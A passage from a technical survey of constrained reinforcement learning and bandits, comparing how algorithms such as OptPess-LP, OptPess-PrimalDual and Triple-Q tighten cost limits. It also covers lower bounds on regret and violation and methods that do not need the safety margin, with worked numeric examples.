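on the safe policy brings the mix exactly to the limit. With no data, w can be set to the largest possible cost. For a limit of 5, a safe cost of 4 and a largest cost of 10, the safe policy gets a weight of 5/6 and the exploratory one 1/6. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation in every episode to linear CMDPs, where features describe the problem and the number of states can be very large. Its learner falls back on the safe policy in only a logarithmic number of episodes.

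### OptPess-PrimalDual: knowing only the safe cost

The second algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, *OptPess-PrimalDual*, assumes that some policy has an expected cost of at most the limit minus δ, but is not given such a policy. It cannot choose only among policies that appear safe under high cost estimates, because at first there may be none. It therefore subtracts (1 + HS)β from its cost estimates, which encourages exploration, and guards against violations only by tightening the constraint by ε_k.

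The learner keeps a virtual queue Q. In episode k it plays the policy with the highest value of

estimated reward - (Q / (δH√k)) × estimated net cost,

which it finds by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, so no linear program is necessary. It then updates the queue with the policy's estimated net cost plus ε_k.

The violation bound follows the same accounting as in the bandit case:

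violation ≤ estimation error + queue length - total tightening.

The proof bounds the first term by about 8H²√(S³AK log K), up to constants inside the logarithm. The part of the queue bound that grows with time is only 8H²√K, because the margin in the price formula cancels the usual 1/δ. The total tightening is about 10H²√(S³AK log K), which exceeds the sum of the two. Only a constant remains, from the early episodes when the tightening is larger than half the margin.

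Regret is of the same order as for OptPess-LP, including the factor 1/δ. The violation guarantee is weaker because violation is bounded rather than zero, and because later episodes below the limit can offset earlier ones above it. The leftover tightening would eventually bring the bound down to zero, as it does for bandits, but in the running example with a limit of 5 this takes on the order of 100 trillion episodes.

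### Forty billion episodes

If p is the accepted probability of failure and L = log(16S²AHk/p), the tightening in episode k is

ε_k = 5H²√(S³A) × (L + 1)/√(kL).

For the running example with p = 0.05, the factor in front is about 31,600.

| Episode k | Tightening ε_k |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 173 |
| 100 million | 18.6 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |
| 40 billion | 1.0 |
| 168 billion | 0.5 |

An episode's total cost is at most 10, so for the first 360 million episodes the learner tightens the constraint by more than the whole range of possible costs. The tightening ε_k falls to the margin δ = 1 after about 40.5 billion episodes, or 15 months at 1,000 episodes per second. The proof of bounded violation requires ε_k ≤ δ/2, which takes about 168 billion episodes.

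The theorem's bound on violation is not useful until then, because it includes the largest possible excess in each of the first 168 billion episodes. A learner could break the limit as badly as possible in every one of those episodes and still satisfy the bound.

A real learner would not necessarily break the limit for 40 billion episodes, because the large tightening makes the queue grow fast. With a limit of 5, the weight on the constraint would be around 33,000 after a million episodes, while the ideal weight in this problem is at most 10. The learner would ignore reward almost completely and choose actions for their low estimated cost. It would probably break the limit while exploring, since its estimates favor actions it has rarely tried. After that, it would probably stay well below the limit and lose reward for a very long time.

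Most of the wait comes from the factor of 31,600, which is squared in the waiting time to give about one billion. The factor reflects a worst case in which the errors in all transition probabilities push the cost in the same direction. Anyone using the method would have to set a much smaller tightening by hand, as Liu, Li and colleagues did for the hospital data. That may work well, but the theorem would no longer apply.

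### Knowing a safe policy and knowing its cost

A learner that knows no safe policy cannot guarantee zero violation from the first episode. Suppose one action has a net cost of -1 and another has a net cost of +1, and the learner does not know which is which. Even though it knows that the margin is 1, the first action it tries may be the unsafe one. Bura and colleagues therefore treat a known safe policy as a necessary assumption.

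The cost of a known safe policy is much easier to obtain, because the learner can play the policy and measure its cost without any violation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a rule for when to stop measuring. In the running example, their rule stops after at most about 44 episodes, but it treats the H costs within an episode as independent measurements of the episode's total. A bound that allows the total to vary over its full range of 0 to 10 gives about 20,000 episodes. Both figures are far below the 150 million episodes for which OptPess-LP may then play the safe policy.

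Errors in the stated cost also have little effect on safety. OptPess-LP plays either the safe policy or a policy whose high cost estimate is within the limit, and neither depends on the stated cost being right. But if the stated cost is too low, the learner may never improve. Suppose the limit is 5, the safe policy really costs 4.8, and the user enters 4. The learner then plays the safe policy until that policy's high cost estimate falls below 4.5, which never happens because the estimate stays above 4.8. Entering a cost that is somewhat too high only adds regret.

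A learner without a safe policy can also limit its violations to an initial search for one. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner explores until it identifies a safe policy, and every later policy is safe. The total violation is at most the largest possible excess times the length of the exploration phase, a bound that does not depend on the length of the run. Unlike the bound for OptPess-PrimalDual, it does not rely on offsetting.

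### Triple-Q: no model of the transitions

Both algorithms store an estimate of each of the 4,000 transition probabilities in the running example. A *model-free* learner stores only the expected future reward and cost of each action in each state and step, which takes 400 numbers for reward and 400 for cost. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, combined this approach with the virtual queue from the bandit algorithm. They named their method *Triple-Q* after its two tables of values, known as Q-functions, and its queue. They state the constraint as a minimum on a useful quantity, which is equivalent to a limit on cost.

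In each state, Triple-Q picks the action with the highest value of

expected future reward - (queue / K^0.2) × expected future cost.

After each step, the algorithm moves the two stored values for the previous action towards what it has just observed. It adds a bonus for rarely tried actions so that it explores without a simulator. It uses the values of the action it took rather than the highest value in each table, because the action with the best combined score may have neither the highest reward nor the lowest cost.

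Changing the constraint's multiplier too often would leave the learner with outdated values, because the multiplier determines which actions it will take later. Triple-Q therefore keeps the multiplier fixed for a *frame* of K^0.6 episodes, where K is the total number of episodes. It then updates the queue with the average cost in that frame plus a tightening ε, and resets its visit counts so that new observations have more weight. With K = 100,000, there are 100 frames of 1,000 episodes each.

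Long frames slow the response to overspending. The queue can reach order K^0.2, and each unit stands for K^0.6 units of total cost, so the overshoot can reach order K^0.8. Errors in the stored values add up to the same order. To cancel both, the tightening is

ε = 8√(SAH⁶ι³) / K^0.2, with ι = 128 log(√(2SAH) K).

The total tightening is then also of order K^0.8. By the mixing argument, regret grows as K^0.8/δ, compared with √K/δ for the two algorithms that estimate transitions. For a million episodes, K^0.8 is about 63,000 and √K is 1,000.

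For a large enough K, Wei and colleagues prove zero cumulative violation at the end of the run, both in expectation and with high probability. The learner does not take the margin as an input. But a user who wants to know whether the theorem applies does need it, because the theorem requires

K ≥ (16√(SAH⁶ι³)/δ)⁵.

In the running example this is about 6 × 10⁵⁶ episodes. Even with ι set to 1 it would be about 10²⁵. A further condition, K ≥ e^(1/δ), matters only when the margin is very small.

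The experiments used far fewer episodes. In a grid world where the agent may hit obstacles at most six times per episode on average, Triple-Q learned a good policy within the limit after about 20,000 episodes, averaged over five trials. For a run of that length, the formula gives a tightening above 50,000 even in a problem with one state, one action and one step. A learner with that tightening would have had no reason to pursue reward, so the experiment almost certainly used a smaller value. The result therefore supports the design of the algorithm but does not test the theorem. Wei and colleagues also ran a version with neural networks.

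### A safe final policy from a simulator

When a policy is trained in a simulator, violations during training may not matter, and only the resulting policy has to be safe. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. The learner can query the simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. The problem has no fixed end, and rewards and costs are discounted by a factor γ per step. Bai and colleagues scale the totals so that a policy's reward lies between 0 and 1.

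The learner keeps a guess at how often the final policy should use each action in each state. It draws an action and state according to that guess, with some random exploration, and asks the simulator for the next state. It then adjusts the guess and the prices, and after T samples it derives the final policy from the average of all its guesses. The limit in the price update is stricter than the real one by a constant of order

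(1/(1 - γ)) × √(SA/T)

for one constraint, up to a logarithm. The learner must know δ or a lower bound on it, which it uses to cap the prices at 4/δ.

If the average overshoot is C/√T, the earlier accounting gives the number of samples that keeps the loss from tightening below a:

T ≥ C²/(a²δ²).

The same type of bound without tightening also needs order 1/(a²δ²) samples, so zero violation adds only a constant factor.

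Bai and colleagues compare this with Triple-Q, whose average regret is of order K^(-0.2), so it needs on the order of 1/a⁵ episodes to reach accuracy a. At an accuracy of 0.01, the two rates give 10,000 and 10 billion, ignoring constants. The comparison is uneven because Triple-Q has to reach each state by acting, while a learner with a simulator can sample any state directly, which removes most of the difficulty of exploration.

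Another limitation is that the zero-violation guarantee holds only on average over training runs, so someone who trains a single policy would still have to test it.

In the experiment, a server handled a queue of up to five customers, and the learner chose how fast to serve and how many customers to let in. With 100,000 samples and results averaged over 200 runs, the tightened learner satisfied both constraints with slack and earned nearly the same reward as without tightening. The theorem establishes only that a suitable constant in the tightening exists. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.02 by hand, which gives a tightening of about 0.0075. At their stated margin of 0.2, the mixing argument then limits the loss in reward to about 4% of the reward range, consistent with the small difference observed. A follow-up, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022),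 uses the same tightening for policies with general parameters.

### The four methods compared

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the numbers of states, actions and steps. In the last row, a is the accepted loss in reward.

| Method | What it must know | Tightening | Reward given up | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a safe policy, and a bound on its cost that it can measure | high cost estimates, no fixed ε | regret √K/δ | zero in every episode, with high probability |
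| OptPess-PrimalDual | the margin | order 1/√k in episode k | regret √K/δ | bounded cumulative violation, with high probability |
| Triple-Q | the number of episodes | order K^(-0.2), constant | regret K^0.8/δ | zero cumulative violation at the end of a sufficiently long run |
| Bai and colleagues | the margin, and access to a simulator | order 1/√T, constant | at most a after 1/(a²δ²) samples | zero for the final policy, on average over training runs |

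If every episode must be safe in expectation, only OptPess-LP is suitable, and it needs a safe policy to start from. If the cost only has to balance out over time, OptPess-PrimalDual has the better regret bound and Triple-Q needs less memory and computation, but neither theorem covers a run of practical length in the example. The method of Bai and colleagues avoids real violations during training if there is a simulator whose costs and transitions match those of the real system.

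## The cost of a small or missing margin: lower bounds, 2022 to 2026

Most of the guarantees described so far get worse as the margin δ shrinks. In the 2021 bandit algorithm of Liu, Li and colleagues, the regret bound contains terms in 1/δ and 1/δ³, and the wait for zero violation grows as 1/δ⁴. Liu, Li and colleagues left open whether such factors come from the problem itself or only from the algorithm and its proof. Since then, several papers have proved *lower bounds*, which apply to every learner, whether or not it tightens its limit. They show that some of the 1/δ factors are unavoidable. With noisy costs and no margin, no learner can guarantee both bounded violation and regret of order √T.

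### What tightening costs and what no learner can avoid

Tightening by ε can cause a loss of up to ε/δ per round, as in the earlier example with three actions, even if the learner already knows every cost. The example does not show that a learner has to tighten by a particular amount, or at all.

Proofs of lower bounds usually compare two problems that the learner can barely tell apart but that require different behavior. Suppose a learner must keep its expected net cost at or below zero in every round. A safe action earns nothing and has a net cost of -δ. An ordinary action earns 1, and its average net cost is either 0 or 1/√T. The best policy always plays the ordinary action if that average is 0, but has to mix in the safe action if it is 1/√T.

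With 10,000 rounds and a margin of 0.1, the higher cost is 0.01, and in that case the learner must play the safe action with probability 0.01/0.11, or in about 900 rounds. If realized costs have a standard deviation of 1, the total cost over the whole run differs between the two cases by 100, which is only one standard deviation of that total, so the learner cannot reliably tell them apart. To be safe in the higher-cost case, it must play the safe action almost as often in the other case, where doing so is unnecessary and loses about 900 in reward.

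In general this loss is of order √T/δ. A learner that knew the costs and tightened its limit by 1/√T would lose 1,000 in the same example. For learners that must be safe in every round, a tightening of order 1/√T therefore gives the smallest possible loss, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves a bound of this kind for learners that start from a known safe policy. Let d be the margin of that policy, which may be smaller than δ, the largest margin of any policy. Regret is then at least of order

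√T/δ + 1/(dδ),

even with three actions, one constraint and episodes of a single step.

The term 1/(dδ) comes from the rounds needed to find a safer policy. The learner has two high-reward actions, one with a margin of δ and one unsafe, but does not know which is which. To stay safe in either case, it can play the two with a total probability of only about d/δ. It needs about 1/δ² observations to tell them apart, which takes about 1/(dδ) rounds. With d = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, it can try them in about 10% of rounds and needs about 100 observations, so it relies on the known policy for about 1,000 rounds.

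This term is larger than √T/δ only when T is below 1/d², or 10,000 rounds in the example. In longer runs, regret depends mainly on the best margin of any policy, not on the margin of the policy the learner knows. The √T/d bounds for Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm and for OptPess-LP are therefore higher than necessary when d is much smaller than δ. An algorithm in the 2026 paper matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

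The same paper reports two earlier lower bounds of order √T/δ for losses that an adversary chooses. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) gives one for bandits, and *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) gives one for CMDPs. The CMDP bound covers every learner whose positive violation grows more slowly than √T, so allowing a small violation does not remove the factor 1/δ.

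None of these results settles the question that Liu, Li and colleagues left open. Their learner can offset early violations with later slack, and in the main version it sees every action's cost before it chooses. Their 1/δ⁴ wait may still come from the proof rather than the problem. At least one published factor was avoidable, since Yu and colleagues replaced the 1/δ in the 2017 violation bound with a log T in 2026.

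### Zero violation with a simulator

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) showed that a factor of 1/δ² in the number of samples is unavoidable if the final policy must not violate the constraint at all, but is not needed if slight violation is allowed. The bound for the simulator method of Bai and colleagues contained this factor with or without tightening, which made zero violation appear to require almost no extra samples.

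Their learner knows the rewards and costs but has to estimate the transition probabilities from the simulator. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, and discounting limits their totals to H = 1/(1 - γ), where γ is the discount factor. The final policy's reward must be at most a below the best reward. The table gives the number of samples for S states and A actions, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The examples use 10 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and a = 0.1.

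| Violation of the final policy | Samples | Example, δ = 1 | Example, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most a | SAH³/a² | 4 million | 4 million |
| none | SAH⁵/(a²δ²) | 400 million | 40 billion |

The number in the first row is the same as for a problem without any constraint. Zero violation multiplies it by H²/δ².

Vaswani and colleagues explain the factor with two actions. One has reward H and net cost +δ, and the other has reward 0 and net cost -δ. The best policy plays each half the time and earns H/2, or 5 when H is 10. Now suppose the learner estimates the cost of the safer action 0.1 too high:

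- With a margin of 1, it believes that the safer action has a net cost of -0.9. It plays that action 52.6% of the time and loses 0.26 in reward.
- With a margin of 0.1, it believes that the safer action only just meets the limit. It plays that action all the time and loses the entire 5.

For small errors e, the loss is about He/(4δ), so the learner has to estimate costs to within about aδ/H to keep the loss near a. An error in the other direction doesn't reduce the reward but puts the policy over the limit by up to e/2. If the policy may exceed the limit by a, errors of about that size are acceptable, and the required accuracy no longer depends on the margin. Since the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, reducing that error from a to aδ/H accounts for the whole factor H²/δ².

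### How the algorithm tightens the constraint

To reach zero violation, the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues takes four steps:

1. It draws the same number of next states for every state and action, and estimates the transition probabilities from them.
2. It tightens the limit by ε = aδ/(20H).
3. It runs a primal-dual method on the estimated problem, with a price ceiling of about 4H/δ, and solves for the best policy at each price. Tiny random changes to the rewards make the best action in each state unique, which the proof requires.
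4. It returns a policy that picks one of these solutions at random and follows it.

In the example with a margin of 1, ε is only 0.0005. By the mixing argument, tightening reduces the best reward by at most Hε/δ = a/20, a small loss whatever the margin. But a smaller margin requires more samples, because the estimation error has to fit inside a tightening that shrinks in proportion to δ.

When the policy may violate the constraint by up to a, the algorithm loosens the limit by 3a/8 instead of tightening it. The true optimal policy then meets the loosened limit in the estimated problem despite estimation errors. Loosening also gives the estimated problem a margin even if the real problem has none, which keeps the constraint's Lagrange multiplier bounded.

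The strict version takes δ as an input. If δ is unknown, the learner can estimate it to within a factor of two using about SAH³/δ² extra samples.

### Why fewer samples are not enough

For the lower bound, Vaswani and colleagues construct a base problem and SA variants, each of which changes a single transition probability. The agent first moves to one of several branches, where it can enter a rewarding state, which earns 1 per step until the process leaves it, or a safe state, which earns nothing. Using only the rewarding state violates the constraint by an amount comparable to δ, while using only the safe state satisfies it with a margin of δ, so the best policy mixes the two.

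In each variant, one action in one rewarding state keeps the process there slightly longer. The paper's constraint sets a minimum on a useful quantity, and a longer stay also earns slightly more of it. This gain is only about aδ/H, too small to matter without the constraint, but it lets the policy enter the rewarding state more often. The best reward therefore rises by about a, which is H/δ times the gain.

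An algorithm that is guaranteed to come within a of the best reward with no violation must therefore determine whether such an action exists. Checking one action takes about H³/(aδ/H)² = H⁵/(a²δ²) samples, and there are SA actions to check, so the total is about SAH⁵/(a²δ²). This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound describes the hardest problems, for γ close to 1 and small a. If the constraint does not affect the best policy, a learner may need far fewer samples.

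*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* later extended these results to a learner that has no simulator and has to reach each state by acting, in episodes of H steps. It obtains the same two rates, so the lack of a simulator does not change the order of the sample complexity. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) again tightens the limits to reach zero violation. With several constraints, δ may be much smaller than the room available on each constraint separately. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the same two goals for linear CMDPs.

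*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers undiscounted problems, where reward and cost are long-run averages per step. The learner tightens the limit by aδ/32, and the number of samples per state and action grows as 1/(a²δ²), multiplied by a factor for how slowly the process settles. A small margin requires longer planning as well as more accurate estimates, because the method approximates the problem with a discounted one whose horizon, 1/(1 - γ), has to grow as 1/(aδ). If the settling factor is 10 and both a and δ are 0.1, this horizon is 128,000 steps.

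### Noisy costs without a margin

The sample bounds for zero violation grow to infinity as δ approaches zero, but they apply to a single final policy. Aggarwal proves a limit for learners judged by cumulative violation when costs are noisy and there may be no margin.

In each round, the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. It faces one of two problems:

| Problem | Net cost of x | Best permitted x | Margin |
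|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | δ(x - 1) | 1 | δ |
| Strict | δx | 0 | none |

The two net costs differ only by the constant δ. The learner knows the slope but observes the net cost with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If it subtracts δx from each observation, the remainder has mean -δ in the loose problem and mean 0 in the strict one, whatever x it picked. Trying different values of x therefore doesn't help it tell the two problems apart any faster.

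In the loose problem, the learner loses 1 - x in every round, where x is its choice. In the strict problem, its total violation is δ times the sum of its choices. No choice makes the strict problem's constraint function negative, so the learner cannot offset its violation, and all measures of violation give the same number.

Let Z be the average of 1 - x over the run, which measures how cautious the learner was. R is its expected regret in the loose problem, and V is its expected violation in the strict problem. The proof has four steps:

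1. The expected value of Z is R/T in the loose problem and 1 - V/(δT) in the strict one.
2. Let J be the probability of the observations in the strict problem divided by their probability in the loose one. The expected value of Z in the strict problem equals the expected value of J × Z in the loose problem.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the latter is at most the square root of the expected J² times the square root of the expected Z². For Gaussian noise, the expected J² is exp(Tδ²/σ²). Since Z lies between 0 and 1, Z² is at most Z. This gives

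   1 - V/(δT) ≤ exp(Tδ²/(2σ²)) × √(R/T).

4. Suppose the learner guarantees a violation of at most M in every problem, where M is at most T/2. The guarantee must also hold for the pair with δ = 2M/T. The left-hand side is then at least 1/2, and so

   R ≥ (T/4) × exp(-4M²/(σ²T)).

The table gives the resulting minimums for σ = 1. Each applies to the learner's worst case over all such problems, not to every run.

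| Horizon T | Regret if violation is at most 10 | Regret if violation is at most √T | Violation if regret is at most √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,402 | 46 | 90 |
| 1 million | 249,900 | 4,579 | 1,175 |
| 100 million | 25 million | 457,900 | 13,986 |

A learner that guarantees bounded violation has a worst-case regret of about a quarter of the horizon T. If it allows a violation of √T, its worst-case regret still grows in proportion to T, but the lower bound is only about 0.5% of T, which is less than √T at 10,000 rounds. If it guarantees regret of order √T, its worst-case violation is at least of order √(T log T). The logarithm makes little difference at these horizons, where the lower bound on violation rises only from 0.9 to 1.4 times √T.

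Aggarwal's own algorithm, LEDGER, shows that these growth rates are attainable. It keeps a virtual queue of observed overspending and weights the constraint by a multiplier that grows exponentially with the queue. Without a margin, it has regret of order √T and violation of order √(T log T). But the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For a million rounds, with σ and the other problem constants equal to 1, the upper bound on violation is about 130,000, roughly a hundred times the lower bound.

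The lower bound does not apply when the learner observes costs exactly, since it could then distinguish the two problems from a single observation. A learner that knows the whole constraint function can use Zinkevich's projection method and never violate the constraint, with or without a margin. The bound also does not apply under Slater's condition, which rules out the strict problem. It does apply to a learner that knows only that x = 0 is safe in both problems, because this action has no margin in the strict problem.

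Achieving both bounded violation and √T regret therefore requires a margin or exact information about the constraint. This holds whether the noise comes from measurement or is in the costs themselves, as long as the constraint applies to the average cost, because the learner's observations are the same in both cases.

### Margins that shrink with the horizon

The δ in Aggarwal's proof depends on the horizon. At a million rounds, the pair of problems that forces a violation of 1,175 has δ = 0.00235. Only the loose problem in each pair has a margin, and Aggarwal states no bound for when every problem has at least a small margin.

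A small change to the argument covers the smallest margins. Subtract m from the net cost in the strict problem, so that x = 0 leaves a margin of m, and let δ = 4m. The learner can now save up to m per round to offset overspending. If its violation is at most mT, the same four steps give

R ≥ (T/4) × exp(-9Tm²/σ²).

With a million rounds, σ = 1 and m = 0.00078, regret is at least 1,047 unless the violation exceeds 780. So a guaranteed margin of order √(log T/T) is too small to allow both bounded violation and √T regret.

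The 1/δ⁴ wait of Liu, Li and colleagues fits into the run only if the margin is at least of order T^(-1/4), which is about 0.03 at a million rounds before including the theorem's large constants. Neither argument determines the smallest possible violation for margins between 0.0008 and 0.03.

For learners that must be safe in every round, the √T/δ lower bound on regret also holds when δ shrinks with T, as long as the known policy has the full margin and δ is at least 1/√T. These learners therefore cannot keep regret to order √T if the margin tends to zero as T grows. For example, at δ = T^(-1/4), regret is at least of order T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 at a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

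## Learning without knowing the margin, 2022 to 2026

Many tightening algorithms take the margin δ as an input, but outside budget problems the user may not be able to know it. Guessing too low usually lowers reward but keeps the bound on violation, which can be lost if the guess is too high. Since 2022, several papers have given algorithms that do not need the value of δ, and some that do not need a margin at all. Without a margin, though, these algorithms let violation grow at least as fast as √T, so they do not replace tightening where violation must stay bounded.

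### Where the algorithms use δ

Some algorithms use δ to set a ceiling on the dual variable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal price can be as high as 1/δ, and a ceiling below the ideal price can cause heavy overspending. Suppose the advertiser's price should settle at 0.6 but has a ceiling of 0.5. At that price the large advertisement always scores higher than the free listing, so the learner buys it every time and overspends by 6,000 in 10,000 rounds. Zhou and Ji's ceiling is twice the highest possible ideal price, so it is still high enough if the user's guess g for δ is less than 2δ.

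Other algorithms don't cap the dual variable, but use δ to compute it from a queue. Liu, Li and colleagues divide the queue by V_t, which is proportional to δ. If V_t is too large, the dual variable responds too slowly, but it can still reach any level, so the error makes the queue longer without causing the algorithm to violate the constraint in every round.

A user also needs to know the margin δ to check whether the tightened problem has a solution, and so whether a theorem applies. In *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints: Zero Constraint Violation and Bandit Feedback* (2023), the tightening at round t is C/√t, which falls to half the margin at round (2C/δ)². The proof requires this to happen by round √T, so it assumes a horizon T of at least (2C/δ)⁴. With C = 3 and a margin of 0.1, the tightening falls to half the margin at round 3,600, but the theorem requires a horizon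 of at least about 13 million rounds.

### What a wrong guess does

The one-constraint algorithm of Liu, Li and colleagues is a convenient test case because δ enters it only through V_t. Their paper does not analyze wrong guesses, so what follows is a calculation from the published proof, for the version in which the learner sees costs before acting. If the user enters g, then V_t is about 0.82g√t, while the tightening is still 2.45/√t. After t rounds:

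- the accumulated tightening is about 4.9√t, whatever the guess;
- the growing part of the bound on the queue is 4V_t/δ, or about 3.3√t × g/δ.

The violation bound reaches zero only if the tightening grows faster than the queue, which requires g to be less than 1.5δ. If g equals 1.5δ, the two growth terms cancel and the bound is constant. If g is larger, the bound grows as √t.

The guess has the opposite effect on regret. The loss from tightening is at most 4.9√t/δ, which does not depend on g, but the reward the learner gives up to keep its queue short is at most about 2.45√t/g. The table shows both effects for a true margin of 0.5. Its regret bound omits constants and estimation error.

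| Guess g | Rounds until the violation bound is zero | Regret from the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 34√t |
| 0.25 | 22,500 | 20√t |
| 0.5 (correct) | 90,000 | 15√t |
| 0.6 | 250,000 | 14√t |
| 0.7 | 2.25 million | 13√t |
| 1 | never; the bound grows as 1.6√t | 12√t |

The table uses the proof's constants before rounding. Guessing 40% too high makes the wait 25 times longer and barely lowers the regret bound. Guessing five times too low more than doubles the regret bound but shortens the wait, so an unsure user should guess low.

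The factor 1.5 comes from a loose proof, which allows the tightening to use up half the margin and requires a long queue to shrink by δ/4 per round. Late in a run, the tightening is tiny and a slower decline would be enough. If the proof accounted for both, the bound on the queue would approach V_t/δ and the guess could be almost six times too high, though the wait would be longer. In an easy problem, even the largest guess the algorithm accepts may do no harm. For the advertiser, g = 1 gives a queue of about 49 at round 10,000, while the tightening totals 486, so the advertiser ends about 437 below its limit.

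The same calculation suggests that the learner can avoid guessing the margin δ by letting g shrink as 1/log t, which eventually falls below 1.5δ for any positive δ. This takes about 800 rounds for a margin of 0.1, but more than 4 billion for a margin of 0.03. V_t still increases after the first few rounds, as the proof requires, so the violation bound again reaches zero after a wait that does not depend on the horizon. One term of the regret bound gains a factor of log t. Zero violation after a fixed time therefore requires a positive margin, but the learner does not have to know its value.

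### Measuring the margin first

A user who knows a safe action can measure its margin. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest running the action for a while but don't say how long. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a stopping rule. The learner plays the safe action until its average saving is at least three times this bound, then uses the average minus the bound as its guess. The guess lies between half the action's margin and the full margin. For net costs between -1 and 1 and 95% confidence, this takes at most about 118/δ² rounds, plus a small correction for checking the average repeatedly. That is about 470 rounds at a margin of 0.5 and 11,800 at 0.1, and each round loses at most 1 in reward.

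This guess is very unlikely to be too high, so the violation guarantee still holds. But the safe action may have a much smaller margin than the best mix of actions. If its margin is 0.1 per round and the best mix's is 0.5, the user incurs the higher regret in the first row of the table.

Without a known safe action, the learner has to search for one. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) describes a 2022 framework by Matteo Castiglioni and colleagues that spends about √T rounds estimating the margin δ and then treats the estimate as the true value. The search adds only order √T to regret, but it can miss small margins. In a run of a million rounds, the search lasts about 1,000. If the learner divides these equally among ten actions, its estimate of each action's average cost is off by about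 0.1, so it cannot reliably detect a smaller margin. The method also requires costs drawn from a fixed distribution, because otherwise early costs may be no guide to later ones.

### What the value of δ is worth

In *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints*, Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues (2023) give guarantees both with and without a known margin. They treat the problem as a repeated game between two learning algorithms. One picks actions to maximize reward minus weighted net cost. The other divides a total weight P among the constraints to minimize the same quantity. It can also assign part of P to a dummy constraint whose net cost is always zero, which lowers the weight on the real ones. The approach works with any two algorithms that have low regret in this game. Slivkins and colleagues use a method that predicts rewards and costs from the context by regression.

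With a known margin, they set P = 2/δ, after converting their margin from a share of the budget to an amount per round. The proof has three steps, where ν is the players' combined regret per round plus an allowance for random variation:

1. Since both players have low regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than ν by changing its strategy.
2. The average reward r is therefore at most 2ν below the best policy's reward r*.
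3. If v is the average overspend on the worst constraint, the equilibrium also implies (r* - r) + Pv ≤ 2ν.

The proof uses Slater's condition only after this last inequality, as Zhou and Ji's proof does. With a margin, overspending by v can raise the reward by at most v/δ, so v is at most 2νδ. Without a margin, the proof can use only the bound of 1 on the difference between rewards, which gives v ≤ (1 + 2ν)/P.

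A small example shows why this second bound is weaker. Suppose the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, earns reward x, and has the limit x² ≤ 0, which only x = 0 meets. With a penalty of P per unit of violation, where P is at least 1/2, the best choice is x = 1/(2P). This violates the limit by 1/(4P²) in every round, which is above zero for every finite P.

A higher P reduces overspending but enlarges the payoffs in the game, so the players' regret grows in proportion to P√T. Without a margin, the total violation is about T/P plus a term of the same order as the regret. The best P is of order T^(1/4), which makes the bounds on regret and violation both of order T^(3/4). With a known margin δ, both are of order √T/δ. For a million rounds and ignoring constants, the bound is 31,600 without the margin, 2,000 with a known margin of 0.5, and 10,000 with a known margin of 0.1. Knowing the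 margin does not improve the bound if the margin is below about 0.03.

The first version of the √T result required the optimal policy itself to have a margin, which excluded any problem where the constraint is binding. Xingyu Zhou improved the proof in 2024 so that it requires only that some policy have a margin.

The 2024 revision also has a variant that, with high probability, achieves zero violation at the end of the run. The variant reduces every budget by a small fraction. This makes a maximum stricter but a minimum easier to meet, so for minimums the algorithm also subtracts twice the reduction from the recorded consumption. Each constraint then becomes stricter by 16R/(δT) per round, where R is a regret bound of order √T. P doubles to 4/δ because the tightening may use up half the margin.

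The tightening must be at most δ/2, which would require 1,024/δ⁴ rounds if R were exactly √T. That is about 16,000 rounds at a margin of 0.5 and 10 million at 0.1. Regret rises from order √T/δ to order √T/δ², consistent with the earlier accounting for an overshoot of order √T/δ.

### A price without a ceiling

Guo and Liu (2024), in *Stochastic Constrained Contextual Bandits via Lyapunov Optimization Based Estimation to Decision Framework*, removed δ from the algorithm. Their learner keeps a virtual queue Q without tightening the constraint, and uses Q/V as the constraint's multiplier. V depends on the horizon and the accuracy of the predictions, but not on δ. The multiplier has no upper limit, so it can grow as large as the problem requires.

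The learner chooses actions at random, with lower probabilities for actions that score far below the best one. A large multiplier Q/V widens these gaps in score, so Guo and Liu divide them by 1 + Q/V, which keeps them on a similar scale as Q/V changes.

Over T rounds with margin δ, regret and violation are both of order T^(3/4), or √T/δ² if that is smaller. At a million rounds, √T/δ² is smaller only for margins above about 0.18. For a margin of 0.5 it is 4,000, twice the figure for a learner that knows the margin. In experiments on classification and ranking data, the algorithm earned more reward with less violation than Slivkins and colleagues' algorithm.

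### Why low regret over the whole run is not enough

Bernasconi and colleagues also allow rewards and costs to change arbitrarily over time, as long as one fixed mix of actions has a margin of δ in every round. They show that two players with low regret can still violate the limit in proportion to T. The table gives their example for 9,000 rounds and a margin of 1.

| Rounds | Safe action | Action A | Action B |
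|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3,000 | reward 0, net cost -1 | reward 0, net cost 0 | reward 1, net cost 0 |
| 3,001 to 6,000 | reward 0, net cost -1 | reward 1, net cost 0 | reward 0, net cost 0 |
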